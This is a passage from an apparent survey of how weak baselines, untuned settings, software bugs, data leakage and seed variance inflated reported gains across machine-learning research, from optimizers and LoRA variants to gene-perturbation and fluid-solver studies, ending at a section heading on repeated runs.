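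Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately. They tried a range of values for one setting at a time, holding the rest fixed, and kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the settings until no change helped. For AdamW on a small model, a longer warm-up (the period in which the learning rate rises from zero) lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch lowered it to 3.263. They did this for models with up to about 500 million parameters and extrapolated the settings to models with 1.2 billion.

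To measure a speed-up, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training data and calculated

speed-up = D_AdamW / D_new

where D_new is the data the new optimizer used and D_AdamW is the data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. If a new optimizer gets there with 10 billion tokens (pieces of words) and AdamW would need 14 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

No optimizer had a speed-up over AdamW of more than 1.4. The best ones, such as Muon and Soap, treat a layer's weights as a matrix, while AdamW scales the adjustment to each weight separately. Their speed-ups were about 1.3 or 1.4 on small models, but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size Nesterov AdamW, a small modification of AdamW from 2016, did about as well as Muon. The largest models trained with Muon also scored no higher than those trained with AdamW on a set of question-answering and language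 tasks, averaging 66.98 percent against 67.15.

The remaining gain may be even smaller in practice, because each step takes up to about 10 percent longer with a well-implemented matrix-based optimizer, which could cancel most of a 1.1-fold saving in data. Wen and colleagues also predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but they extrapolated this from much smaller models. The developers of the large language model Kimi K2 chose a version of Muon, so not everyone expects the benefit to disappear at scale.

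Soap's inventors had tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times came closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. But tuning the baseline isn't always enough. The inventors of another optimizer, Sophia, had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would be with shuffled data. With full shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage for models under 500 million parameters.

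In a concurrent study, Semenov and colleagues got a different ranking, with the optimizers Mars and AdEMAMix ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues think batch size explains most of the difference. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, where methods that average out noise have an advantage, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Both groups agree that tuning matters a lot. Their disagreement is about which optimizer has the small lead that remains after tuning.

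### LoRA and its variants

Fine-tuning has a similar problem. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapts a trained language model to a new task without changing its original weights. For a layer with weight matrix W and input x, the output becomes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Training changes only two matrices, A and B, which share a small dimension r, called the rank. Their contribution is scaled by α. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, but at rank 8, A and B together have only 65,536.

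Many researchers have proposed improved versions of LoRA. The PiSSA paper, which starts LoRA's matrices A and B from the main components of the weight matrix W, reported an improvement of about 10 percent on school mathematics problems. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. Only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank.

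They then tuned nine LoRA variants and plain LoRA on four kinds of task, using models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. Each method's best score was within 1 to 2 percent of the others. In mathematics with the smallest model, the best and worst methods were 0.84 points apart. Some variants scored slightly higher than LoRA at high ranks and slightly lower at low ranks.

Each variant had looked better because it needed a different learning rate. In classical theory, the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the sharpest curvature of the loss, because a large step overshoots the minimum where the loss curves steeply. PiSSA starts training at a point with sharper curvature than LoRA does, and its best learning rate in the mathematics experiment was about a tenth of LoRA's. LoRA therefore learns too slowly when both are run at PiSSA's best rate.

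*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how large such an error can be. At a learning rate of one millionth, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.06 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, compared with 52.82 for LoRA. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about a hundred times as large as LoRA's, so it can learn even with tiny steps. Such gains often disappeared when the researchers tried a full range of learning rates.

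### Reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning

Reasoning models write out their steps before answering. Developers train them by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, or by reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and gets a reward for correct answers. In early 2025 many papers reported that reinforcement learning had raised small models' scores on competition mathematics.

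In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) rescored the released models without retraining them. The seed therefore affected only how a finished model picks its words, but a model may still solve a problem with one seed and fail with another. The popular test AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. Scores on the small tests varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds. Moving to a different computer cluster changed one model's AIME score by up to 8 points.

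Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model on the same hardware and software, chose the best sampling settings for each, and averaged over ten seeds on the small tests and three on the larger ones. The table gives average accuracy for some of the models, with each starting model above the models they compared with it.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
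| R1-Distill, 1.5B | starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | reinforcement learning | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7B | starting model | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| OpenThinker, 7B | supervised fine-tuning | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

The OpenRS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several tests, but none of its three models was significantly better than R1-Distill in the new evaluation. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found no significant improvement for STILL-3, though that result was closer. Its lead of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, counting only the variation between seeds, but its lead was under 2 points on AIME 2025 and the other tests, so any gain is narrow at best.

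DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, gained 8 points on each of the two AIME tests. The supervised models did better, and OpenThinker more than doubled its starting model's score on AIME 2024. So the re-run did not show that progress in reasoning was an illusion, or that reinforcement learning never works.

The apparent benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on the choice of starting model. Oat-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning from the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5-Math, scored 79.4 percent on MATH500, compared with 64.3 percent for the base. That gain is real, but the older version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions scored 82.9 percent, so it would be the better choice for someone who wants a good mathematics model. Open Reasoner-Zero, by contrast, beat the instruction-trained version of its own base model on five of six tests.

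*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the surprising claims that came out of this research, including that one training example can work as well as a whole dataset. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, some of which had reported gains from random rewards or from a model's own confidence. They compared each starting model's score in the paper with its score in official releases or standardized evaluations such as that of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were much too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model had in a proper evaluation.

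One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported a score of about 49 percent on MATH500 for the Qwen2.5-Math base model, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3. The paper reported gains of 28.8 points from correct rewards and 21.4 from random ones. Measured from 64.3, the gains would be about 14 and 6 points. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the right format added 16.4 points, bringing it to about 65 percent, almost exactly what Hochlehnert and colleagues measured without training. This fits the suggestion by Chandak and colleagues that much of the training taught the models to cope with the evaluation's format.

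However, the calculation mixes two evaluation setups. A setup that adds 15 points to the starting model might add as much to the trained one, in which case the original gain would stand. Ruling this out would require scoring both models under the same conditions, which requires the trained weights. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and urged researchers to release their weights. Their analysis is good evidence that the papers had not established their gains, but it doesn't show how large the real gains were. It is also not fully independent of the re-run, since Prabhu worked on both.

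### Two bugs in the baseline's software

Some researchers have reported that combining supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a single stage works better than the usual practice of fine-tuning first. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that software bugs had weakened the supervised baseline in many of these comparisons.

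The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch is too large for the processor's memory, the software splits it into smaller parts, calculates a gradient for each and adds the gradients together before changing the weights. With one memory-saving option switched on, DeepSpeed used only the gradient from the first part. A program that split 64 examples into eight equal parts would calculate gradients for all 64 but learn from only eight. Training continued without an error message and the model still improved, so the bug was easy to miss.

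The second bug was in OpenRLHF, another training package, which averaged the loss within each part of a batch and then averaged those averages. If a batch has two parts, one containing a 100-token solution and the other a 900-token solution, each solution gets half the weight, so a token in the short one counts nine times as much as a token in the long one.

Limozin and colleagues trained the supervised baseline with three seeds for each combination of fixes. Its average score on six tests was 48.3 with both bugs, 49.1 with only the averaging bug fixed, 53.4 with only the DeepSpeed bug fixed, and 54.0 with both fixed. A separate implementation, in software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, reached 53.8. The mixed methods had been trained in that software, so the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the baselines.

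At least one weak baseline was caused by training settings rather than a bug. The SRFT paper, which introduced one of the mixed methods, used a learning rate ten times lower than the others and a different batch size. When Limozin and colleagues copied these settings, the baseline scored 48.3. With the settings from two rival papers, it scored 53.8, only 2.1 points below SRFT, even though the baseline used no reinforcement learning.

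After both fixes, the usual sequence averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests. SRFT, the best of the mixed methods, averaged 53.2, a score Limozin and colleagues took from the SRFT paper. On three tests of science and general knowledge, SRFT scored higher, with 62.5 against 59.9. The sequence also led by 22.2 points with a Llama model, but that margin is less reliable because three of the five rival scores came from papers that used a different prompt.

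None of these papers tested a mixed method on top of a properly fine-tuned model, and Limozin and colleagues note that this might still help. Their re-runs of two mixed methods used one seed each and scored below the published figures. This does not affect the main comparison, because the corrected sequence also beat the published scores in mathematics.

### Gene perturbations and the additive model

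Biologists study what a gene does by switching it on or off in a cell and measuring the expression, or activity level, of the other genes. Experiments on every pair of genes would take far too long, so researchers have trained large neural networks to predict the results. Several are foundation models, which are trained on data from millions of cells and then adapted to particular tasks. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other neural networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

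In the first test, they used data in which biologists had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the other half. The simplest useful baseline adds up the effects of the two genes:

y_AB = y_A + y_B − y_0

Here y_A and y_B are the expression levels after activating each gene alone, and y_0 is the level in untreated cells, all on a logarithmic scale. If a gene has level 5 in untreated cells, 6 after activating A and 5.5 after activating B, the additive model predicts 6.5 after activating both. It needs no data on pairs. Across five random splits of the data, all seven neural networks had substantially larger errors than the additive model.

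The sum is hard to beat partly because genes often act additively. Of the 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, only 5,035 departed clearly from the sum. The additive model by definition cannot predict these interactions, so a complex model that predicted them could still be valuable. But none of the networks found them better than a model that predicts no change from untreated cells. The networks rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effect, and were usually wrong when they did.

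Another test was to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that was never perturbed in the training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used two baselines. One was a linear model, and the other was the average expression over all perturbations in the training data, which gives the same prediction whichever gene is perturbed. No neural network consistently beat either baseline.

Earlier papers had reported success partly because their baselines were easy to beat. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared its network with an older network called CPA, a model that predicts no change, and a linear model based on a map of gene regulation. CPA was not designed for unseen genes. The paper that introduced another network, scGPT, included a linear model, but that model appears to have predicted no change for every unseen gene. A simple average over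 other perturbations would have been a harder test.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mostly ran the networks with default settings and stopped fine-tuning after three days, so more tuning might have helped. They asked the networks' developers to check the code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it gave worse results, so the team reported the original ones.

Other groups have found similar results with different simple methods. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that their own baseline outperforms the best deep-learning methods. In *Systema*, a study of ten datasets, two kinds of simple average did about as well as three established models. But foundation models do better on the measures used in some newer benchmarks, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* treats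 the question as open. It advises choosing a measure that suits the intended use. This makes sense because a biologist looking for rare interactions gains little from a low average error.

Pretraining helped most when the data came from other perturbation experiments. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave their linear model information about genes from a separate set of these experiments, which in two of the three tests used a different type of cell. This version consistently beat every other model. Pretraining on data from millions of unperturbed cells helped only slightly.

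### Language models and graphs

Researchers have also applied large language models to graph learning, where they classify items that have both text and links. For example, they predict a scientific paper's topic from its words and citations. In *Big Claims, Small Margins*, Podstawski (2026) compared the results of three recent studies with those of four methods that need little computation, on 24 tasks. One of the four methods, Correct & Smooth, first predicts a paper's topic from word counts, then adjusts the prediction using the known topics of linked papers.

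Podstawski tuned each low-compute method with 50 trials, choosing settings only on validation data, and compared it with the best score that the original study reported for any language-model method. Taking the best reported score introduces selection bias that favors the language-model methods. Even so, Correct & Smooth came within 3 points of that score or beat it on 15 of the 24 tasks, and its median shortfall was 2.3 points. On one task that used Amazon data, it beat that score by 3.5 points.

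But the language-model methods still significantly outperformed Correct & Smooth on 12 of the 22 tasks where the studies gave enough information for a test. On a Reddit dataset, the lead was more than 10 points, and none of the low-compute methods came close. Podstawski did not re-run the language-model methods, so these leads depend on the published scores being right.

There is reason to doubt some of the published scores. One study in the comparison chose its learning rate and weight decay by test accuracy. In another, all 32 baseline scores for this kind of task matched those in an earlier paper, and Podstawski found no statement that they had been copied. Copying can be a serious problem because scores for the same method vary so much between papers. On one shared split of a medical dataset, a method called GraphGPT scored 94.23 percent in one paper and 81.76 percent in another, probably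 under different configurations.

Podstawski also found a mistake in the code of a study by Petkar and colleagues, who had argued that text adds little on Cora, a popular dataset of scientific papers, after text-only models scored below 30 percent. Their released code took the texts and the topics from two files that list the papers in different orders, so most papers got the wrong topic. Podstawski trained a simple text classifier that scored 29.1 percent on the mismatched data and 80.9 percent with the correct topics. Nobody has established that this code produced the published figures.

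### Causes of the lost gains, and what survived

The table sorts these re-runs by the main reason that the reported gains shrank.

| Cause | Field | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned baseline | LSTM language models | no lead for the newer networks |
| Untuned baseline | pretraining optimizers | speed-ups of up to 1.4, falling to 1.1 in the largest models |
| Untuned baseline | LoRA variants | differences of 1–2%, with no consistent winner |
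| Unequal tuning and restarts | GANs | no consistent lead over an early version |
| Careless version of plain training | domain generalization | no lead for the special methods |
| Too few evaluation runs, low starting scores | reinforcement learning for reasoning | DeepScaleR, Open Reasoner-Zero and a few others |
| Software bugs | mixed training methods | SRFT's lead outside mathematics |
| Simple method missing or badly set up | gene perturbations | a benefit from pretraining on perturbation data |
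| Simple method missing | language models on graphs | significant leads on 12 of 22 tasks |

Poor tuning is the most common cause, and the learning rate was often the setting at fault. But tuning would not have revealed every problem. Someone who tuned the supervised baseline in the faulty version of DeepSpeed would have found the best settings for a procedure that ignored much of its data. Limozin and colleagues could see how much was missing because they compared it with a second implementation. Tuning also doesn't help when researchers have picked the wrong baseline, as in the gene studies.

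The most obvious faults also don't always have the largest effects. Choosing settings on the test set is a clear error, but it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points on average, and never by more than 0.91, when Podstawski reconstructed one study's selection procedure for three simpler models. By contrast, a poorly chosen learning rate made the AdamW optimizer look half as fast as it was.

The checks that take the most computation don't always find the most. Wen and colleagues had to train many language models to get a fair comparison, but Hochlehnert and colleagues only had to re-run models that were already trained, and the additive model for gene pairs takes one addition and one subtraction per gene.

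Some of the largest gains that remained after re-running came from better data. OpenThinker was trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and the best predictor of gene perturbations used the results of other perturbation experiments. New algorithms applied to the same data, such as the LoRA variants and the optimizers, mostly kept a small gain or none. DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner-Zero are exceptions, since both improved through reinforcement learning. There are too few cases here to support a general rule.

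## Surveys of papers: how common weak comparisons and missing negative results are

Re-running a published method can take weeks, so each of the re-runs described so far covered only a few methods. To find out how common weak comparisons are, researchers have to read many papers and count the ones that contain them. The count depends on which papers they sample and what rule they use to decide that a comparison is weak.

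### Document retrieval, 1998 to 2018

In ad hoc retrieval, a search system ranks the documents in a fixed collection by how relevant they are to a new query. Researchers mostly test these systems on collections from TREC, a series of public evaluation contests. The usual score is average precision, which is like MAP@R in metric learning but covers the whole ranking instead of only the top R results.

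In *Improvements that don't add up* (2009), Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues checked whether scores on the TREC collections had risen over a decade. They describe their method in a workshop paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*. They went through every paper from the SIGIR conference from 1998 to 2008 and the CIKM conference from 2004 to 2008, found 108 with scores on the TREC collections, and recorded each paper's baseline and improved scores separately.

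Many of the papers claimed significant improvements, but the scores showed no upward trend. Only three papers reported ad hoc results that beat the best automatic entry in the original contest. Terrier, a free search system, scored 0.248 on one collection, better than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. Scores did rise on a different task, finding the key web pages on a topic, so the survey was able to detect progress.

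A field can publish improvements for ten years without making progress if the gains don't add up. Suppose one team adds synonyms to each query and raises a weak system's score from 0.20 to 0.22. Another team starts from the same system, adds words from the top search results and also gets 0.22. If both changes bring in the same documents, a system with both may still score 0.22. Each team's comparison is correct, but a strong system that already finds those documents gains nothing from either idea. Readers had little chance of noticing this because the 108 papers used 83 different variants of the test collections.

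Almost ten years later, Lin (2018) complained that retrieval researchers still compared their methods with cherry-picked results. In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, tested this complaint using published results on one TREC collection from 2004. They searched eleven conferences and journals from 2005 to 2018 and found 109 papers with usable scores. From each paper they took the highest score for the proposed method and the score of the best baseline.

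In 36 papers (33 percent), the baseline scored lower than the median entry in the 2004 contest. In 65 papers (60 percent), even the best new result scored below RM3, an established query-expansion method, run with default settings. The highest score, 0.3686, was from 2009. The first count was lenient because it used each paper's best baseline, so the share of papers with weak baselines may be higher than a third. But some of the papers were about speed or other goals, and a low score isn't a fault in those.

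Yang and colleagues also added five neural models to a well-tuned RM3 system. Only one, DRMM, significantly improved it, from 0.303 to 0.315. They noted a newer neural model with a reported NDCG of 0.538, compared with 0.472 for the system with DRMM. The two results come from different setups, but the gap suggests that the long plateau was ending.

### Network pruning and graph learning

Pruning removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller or faster. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) collected 81 papers on pruning, 79 of them published since 2010. They kept adding papers until the set included every method that its papers compared against. They then recorded which earlier methods each paper used as baselines, and on which datasets and networks.

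More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter with only one. Dozens of methods never appeared in any later comparison. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and even the most common one appeared in only 22 papers. Some researchers unknowingly reinvented old methods. For example, a well-known 2015 paper reintroduced a 1989 idea, removing the smallest weights.

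Blalock and colleagues could therefore conclude only that pruning works, that many methods beat random pruning when many weights are removed, and that switching to a better network usually helps more than pruning. They could not say which method was best or how much the field had progressed. Nor did they show that the gains were illusory, since a method with no proper comparison might still be good. Their survey is also old. Cheng, Zhang and Shi count more than three thousand pruning papers from 2020 to 2024 in the updated version of *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023).

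A larger and more recent survey, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026), used language models to extract 27,723 results from the tables of 885 peer-reviewed graph-learning papers. It checked each result against scores that other papers had already published for the same method on the same dataset. In 67.1 percent of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than such an earlier score. In 38.5 percent of cases, replacing the reported score with the method's best published score would have closed at least half the gap to the best score of any method.

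The 67.1 percent figure probably overstates carelessness. The average paper contributed about 31 results, and one low result was enough to count against it. The rule also compares each result with the best earlier one, so selection bias makes papers look worse. If ten groups run the same method equally well, nine of them will still score below the luckiest. Ritzert treated any difference as significant when neither paper gave a standard deviation, and some of the scores may come from incompatible protocols. The share of individual results that were low was at most 29.6 percent on any dataset.

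The problem was less common on the Open Graph Benchmark datasets, which have a public leaderboard where researchers can look up good baseline scores. On some older datasets, the missing baseline was a plain network that ignores the graph's links. In 57.3 percent of the papers that used Cornell, a small and popular dataset, none of the graph methods scored as high as the best known plain network.

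### Solvers for fluid equations

Engineers predict the flow of air or water by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as speed and pressure change in space and time. A standard solver divides space into a grid and calculates the flow step by step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce an approximate answer faster.

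McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the method's speed with that of a standard solver. They found 82 papers, 76 of which claimed that the machine-learning method outperformed the standard solver. They checked whether each of these 76 compared the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the standard solver was an efficient one for that equation. When unsure, they usually gave the paper the benefit of the doubt. Sixty papers (79 percent) failed at least one check, two were doubtful and 14 passed. The papers that passed tended to claim smaller gains.

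One of the most cited papers illustrates the first rule. It introduced the Fourier neural operator, a network that solved a problem in 0.005 seconds when a standard solver took 2.2 seconds, and claimed speed-ups of up to a thousandfold. But the solver used a 256-by-256 grid and was much more accurate than the network. McGreivy and Hakim found that another standard method could reach comparable accuracy with a 7-by-7 grid. The network was only seven times as fast as this method, even though the network ran on a graphics processor and the method ran on a laptop.

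McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten of the papers that had broken a rule. With a stronger baseline, the standard solver outperformed the networks in seven cases, and the networks kept a smaller lead in the other three. A weak baseline is therefore a reason to doubt a reported gain, but it does not prove that there was none. If seven in ten also held for all 60 papers, 42 of the 76 claims (55 percent) would be wrong. This is only a rough guess, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simple problems to re-run.

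Classifying the papers also required judgment. They emailed each paper's authors to ask about errors and got 15 replies, six of which expressed disagreement. They changed six of the 76 entries as a result.

### Results that nobody reports

McGreivy and Hakim also checked whether papers report negative results. They looked at 400 papers that cite a well-known article in the field, of which 232 gave experimental results in their abstracts. Among those abstracts, 220 (95 percent) mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

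They then took 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are usually much slower than standard solvers. Each paper used a standard solver to check its network's accuracy, so its authors must have known how long the solver took. Only seven of the 60 reported how the speeds compared, five of them in the abstract. Of the 76 papers that claimed a faster method, 61 said so in the abstract. Part of this difference comes from how McGreivy and Hakim chose the samples, because a paper could only be among the 76 if it compared speeds and claimed a faster method. The seven out of 60 is better evidence than the difference between the two groups. Some authors may have thought the slowness too well known to mention, but a reader new to the field would not learn of it from their papers.

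Psychology offers a cleaner test, because some of its journals accept studies before anyone knows the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 96 percent of 152 standard papers but in only 44 percent of 71 papers accepted in advance. Some of the difference may arise because researchers choose advance acceptance for riskier ideas. Machine learning has few outlets for failures. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) mentions a NeurIPS workshop for unexpected negative results and a journal that has had little activity in recent years. A language model trained on this literature is exposed to far more successes than failures, and may or may not pick up the bias.

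### Data leakage in thirty fields

Data leakage gives a model information during training or selection that it would not have in real use, which makes its test score too high. Some researchers have no separate test set. Others put scans of the same patient in both the training and test sets, or predict high blood pressure from a list of drugs that includes the patient's blood-pressure medicine.

Researchers often discover leakage by reviewing papers in their own field. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 such reviews, which found leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list on Princeton University's website had grown to 41 reviews, with 648 affected papers in 30 fields. The 2022 preprint of their paper had given a higher total than the published version, 329 papers. It counted all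 62 papers in a radiology review, while the current list counts only 16 of them.

For 20 of the 41 reviews, the list also gives the number of papers examined. In those 20 reviews combined, 560 of 1,014 papers (55 percent) had leakage. But the rates ranged from 18 of 122 papers in one review of brain imaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging, and one review of legal prediction accounted for 156 of the 560.

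Leakage can inflate the baseline's score as well as the new method's, so it doesn't always create a false improvement over the baseline. It did create one in research on predicting civil wars, where four papers had reported that complex models were much better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models did not do substantially better.

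These numbers apply to scientists who use machine learning to study other subjects, such as disease or war. Kapoor and Narayanan excluded research on machine-learning methods, which is most of what research agents do.

### Years of testing on the same data

Many researchers have tuned and selected models on the same few test sets for years, but the best evidence is that the models' rankings mostly stay the same on new data.

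Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percent. Newer models lost less than older ones, which suggests that the cause was not years of selection on the old test set, since the newest models should then have lost the most. A follow-up study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), added a new test set for ImageNet. The models ranked in almost exactly the same order on the new images, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Accuracy probably fell only because the new images were slightly harder.

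Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants can check their scores on a public test set repeatedly, but a private test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. They compared the public and private rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), however, shows some competitions with a large gap between public and private scores. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a document-ranking leaderboard, the top entry on the public leaderboard ranked third or fourth on average on private queries, though there were only 45 of these. Small test sets are the most vulnerable to overfitting. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, an abstract-reasoning contest, had reported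 about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

Luck inflates the best score more on a small test set than on a large one. Suppose 10,000 equally good entries each have a 50 percent chance of solving any of 100 tasks, and their results are independent. Their scores will have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the luckiest entry will score about 19 points too high. With 50,000 images and a true accuracy of 75 percent, the luckiest of 10,000 entries would score only about 0.7 points too high. Real entrants often copy from each other, and their entries make similar mistakes, which reduces both overestimates.

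This is consistent with the evidence on weak baselines, because a new test set can show whether one trained model is more accurate than another, but not why. In the leaf example, the model trained with the tuned new loss would probably still beat the one trained with the untuned old loss on new photographs. The ranking would not include a model trained with the tuned old loss, because nobody had trained one.

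### Which fields get surveyed

The published rates of weak baselines and leakage are probably higher than the rates in machine learning as a whole, so the 79 percent failure rate for fluid solvers should not be applied to all machine-learning papers. People tend to check the fields they already distrust. Lin, for example, had published his complaint about retrieval before he and his colleagues counted the papers. The list of leakage reviews is even more one-sided, because it includes only fields where someone has found errors.

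The leakage surveys also have an error in the other direction, because they undercount mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code. They therefore missed any mistake that the text did not reveal. Reading the papers would not have uncovered the DeepSpeed bug that weakened so many supervised baselines, for example. Nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

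None of these surveys can give a rate for the whole field, because none re-ran a random sample of papers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) comes closer on a narrower question. It fixed its search terms before anyone read a paper, then drew 320 papers at random from the results. Of the eligible papers that used a language model to judge competing systems, only about 20 percent reported any replication and 46 percent reported any measure of uncertainty. These figures cover only what researchers disclosed, and a comparison reported without error bars can still be correct.

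### From a base rate to a prior

Even a perfect survey of published papers would leave out the ideas that researchers tried and dropped. These matter when a reader wants a prior for a reported gain. Let π be the share of tried ideas that work, p the chance that a working idea shows a gain, and f the chance that a useless one does. If researchers report every gain and nothing else, the chance that a reported gain is real is

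P(real | reported) = πp / (πp + (1 − π)f)

The numerator is the share of all ideas that work and show a gain, and the denominator is the share that show a gain, whether or not they work. The table applies the formula to 1,000 ideas, using invented values. In every row π is 0.1, so 100 ideas work and 900 do not.

| Situation | p | f | Real gains | Empty gains | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
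| One try per idea | 0.8 | 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Ten independent tries per idea | about 1 | 0.40 | 100 | 361 | 22% |
| One try, against an untuned baseline | 0.95 | 0.5 | 95 | 450 | 17% |

In the second row, researchers try each idea ten times and report it if any try shows a gain. A useless idea fails all ten times with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so f rises to 0.40. The extra tries lead researchers to report 20 more ideas that work and 316 more that don't. If the tries share the same data or seeds, their results are not independent and f rises less.

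In the third row, half of the useless ideas show a gain after a single try because their inventors tuned them but not the baseline. As f gets closer to p, a reported gain becomes weaker evidence. If f equals p, the chance that the gain is real is π, the same as before the experiment.

The surveys of weak baselines give some idea of f, the chance that an idea that doesn't work still shows a gain. The share of ideas that work, π, is harder to estimate because it depends on the missing failures. If every result were reported, a reader could calculate π from the share of all tried ideas that show a gain, which is πp + (1 − π)f, where p is the chance that a working idea shows one. In the psychology papers accepted in advance, 44 percent had positive results. If that is the share, and p is 0.8 and f is 0.05, then π is 0.39/0.75, or 0.52. The standard psychology papers had positive results 96 percent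 of the time. No value of π can produce that figure with the same p and f, because only 80 percent of ideas would show a gain even if all of them worked.

Research agents could provide a fuller record of experiments if their logs include every attempt. For example, Karpathy's agent kept 20 changes out of 700 experiments, whereas human researchers seldom publish how many experiments they ran.

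## Random seeds: what theory and repeated training runs show

A useless idea can beat even a well-tuned baseline by luck. Researchers have measured this luck by repeating the same training run with different random seeds, in one case 10,000 times. From this, they can calculate how large a false gain to expect from reporting only the best run, and how many runs they need to tell a real gain from luck.

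### What a seed changes

A computer produces "random" numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. This sequence determines the initial weights, the order of the examples, any random cropping of images, and any dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step to reduce overfitting. If two leaf classifiers start from different weights, they make different mistakes on the first photographs, so training adjusts them differently, and every later adjustment depends on the earlier ones. Both may end up about equally good, but they will misclassify somewhat different photographs, and one will score higher on any particular test set.

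Fixing one source of randomness hardly reduces the spread in loss between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a language model with 300 million parameters five times for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources added independent variation, the combined figure would be √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. Five runs give only a loose estimate, but the pattern suggests that any small early difference can cause most of the variation.

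Runs with the same seed can also differ, because GPUs add numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions, which affects rounding errors, can vary between runs. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), repeats with the same seed and settings ended up to 0.0029 apart. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained small networks on a laptop CPU and could reproduce their weights exactly.

A seed may also control less than researchers intend. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports that its seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not data shuffling. All three runs in each group saw the examples in the same order, so the reported spread is probably too small.

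### Repeated runs from 2017 to 2021

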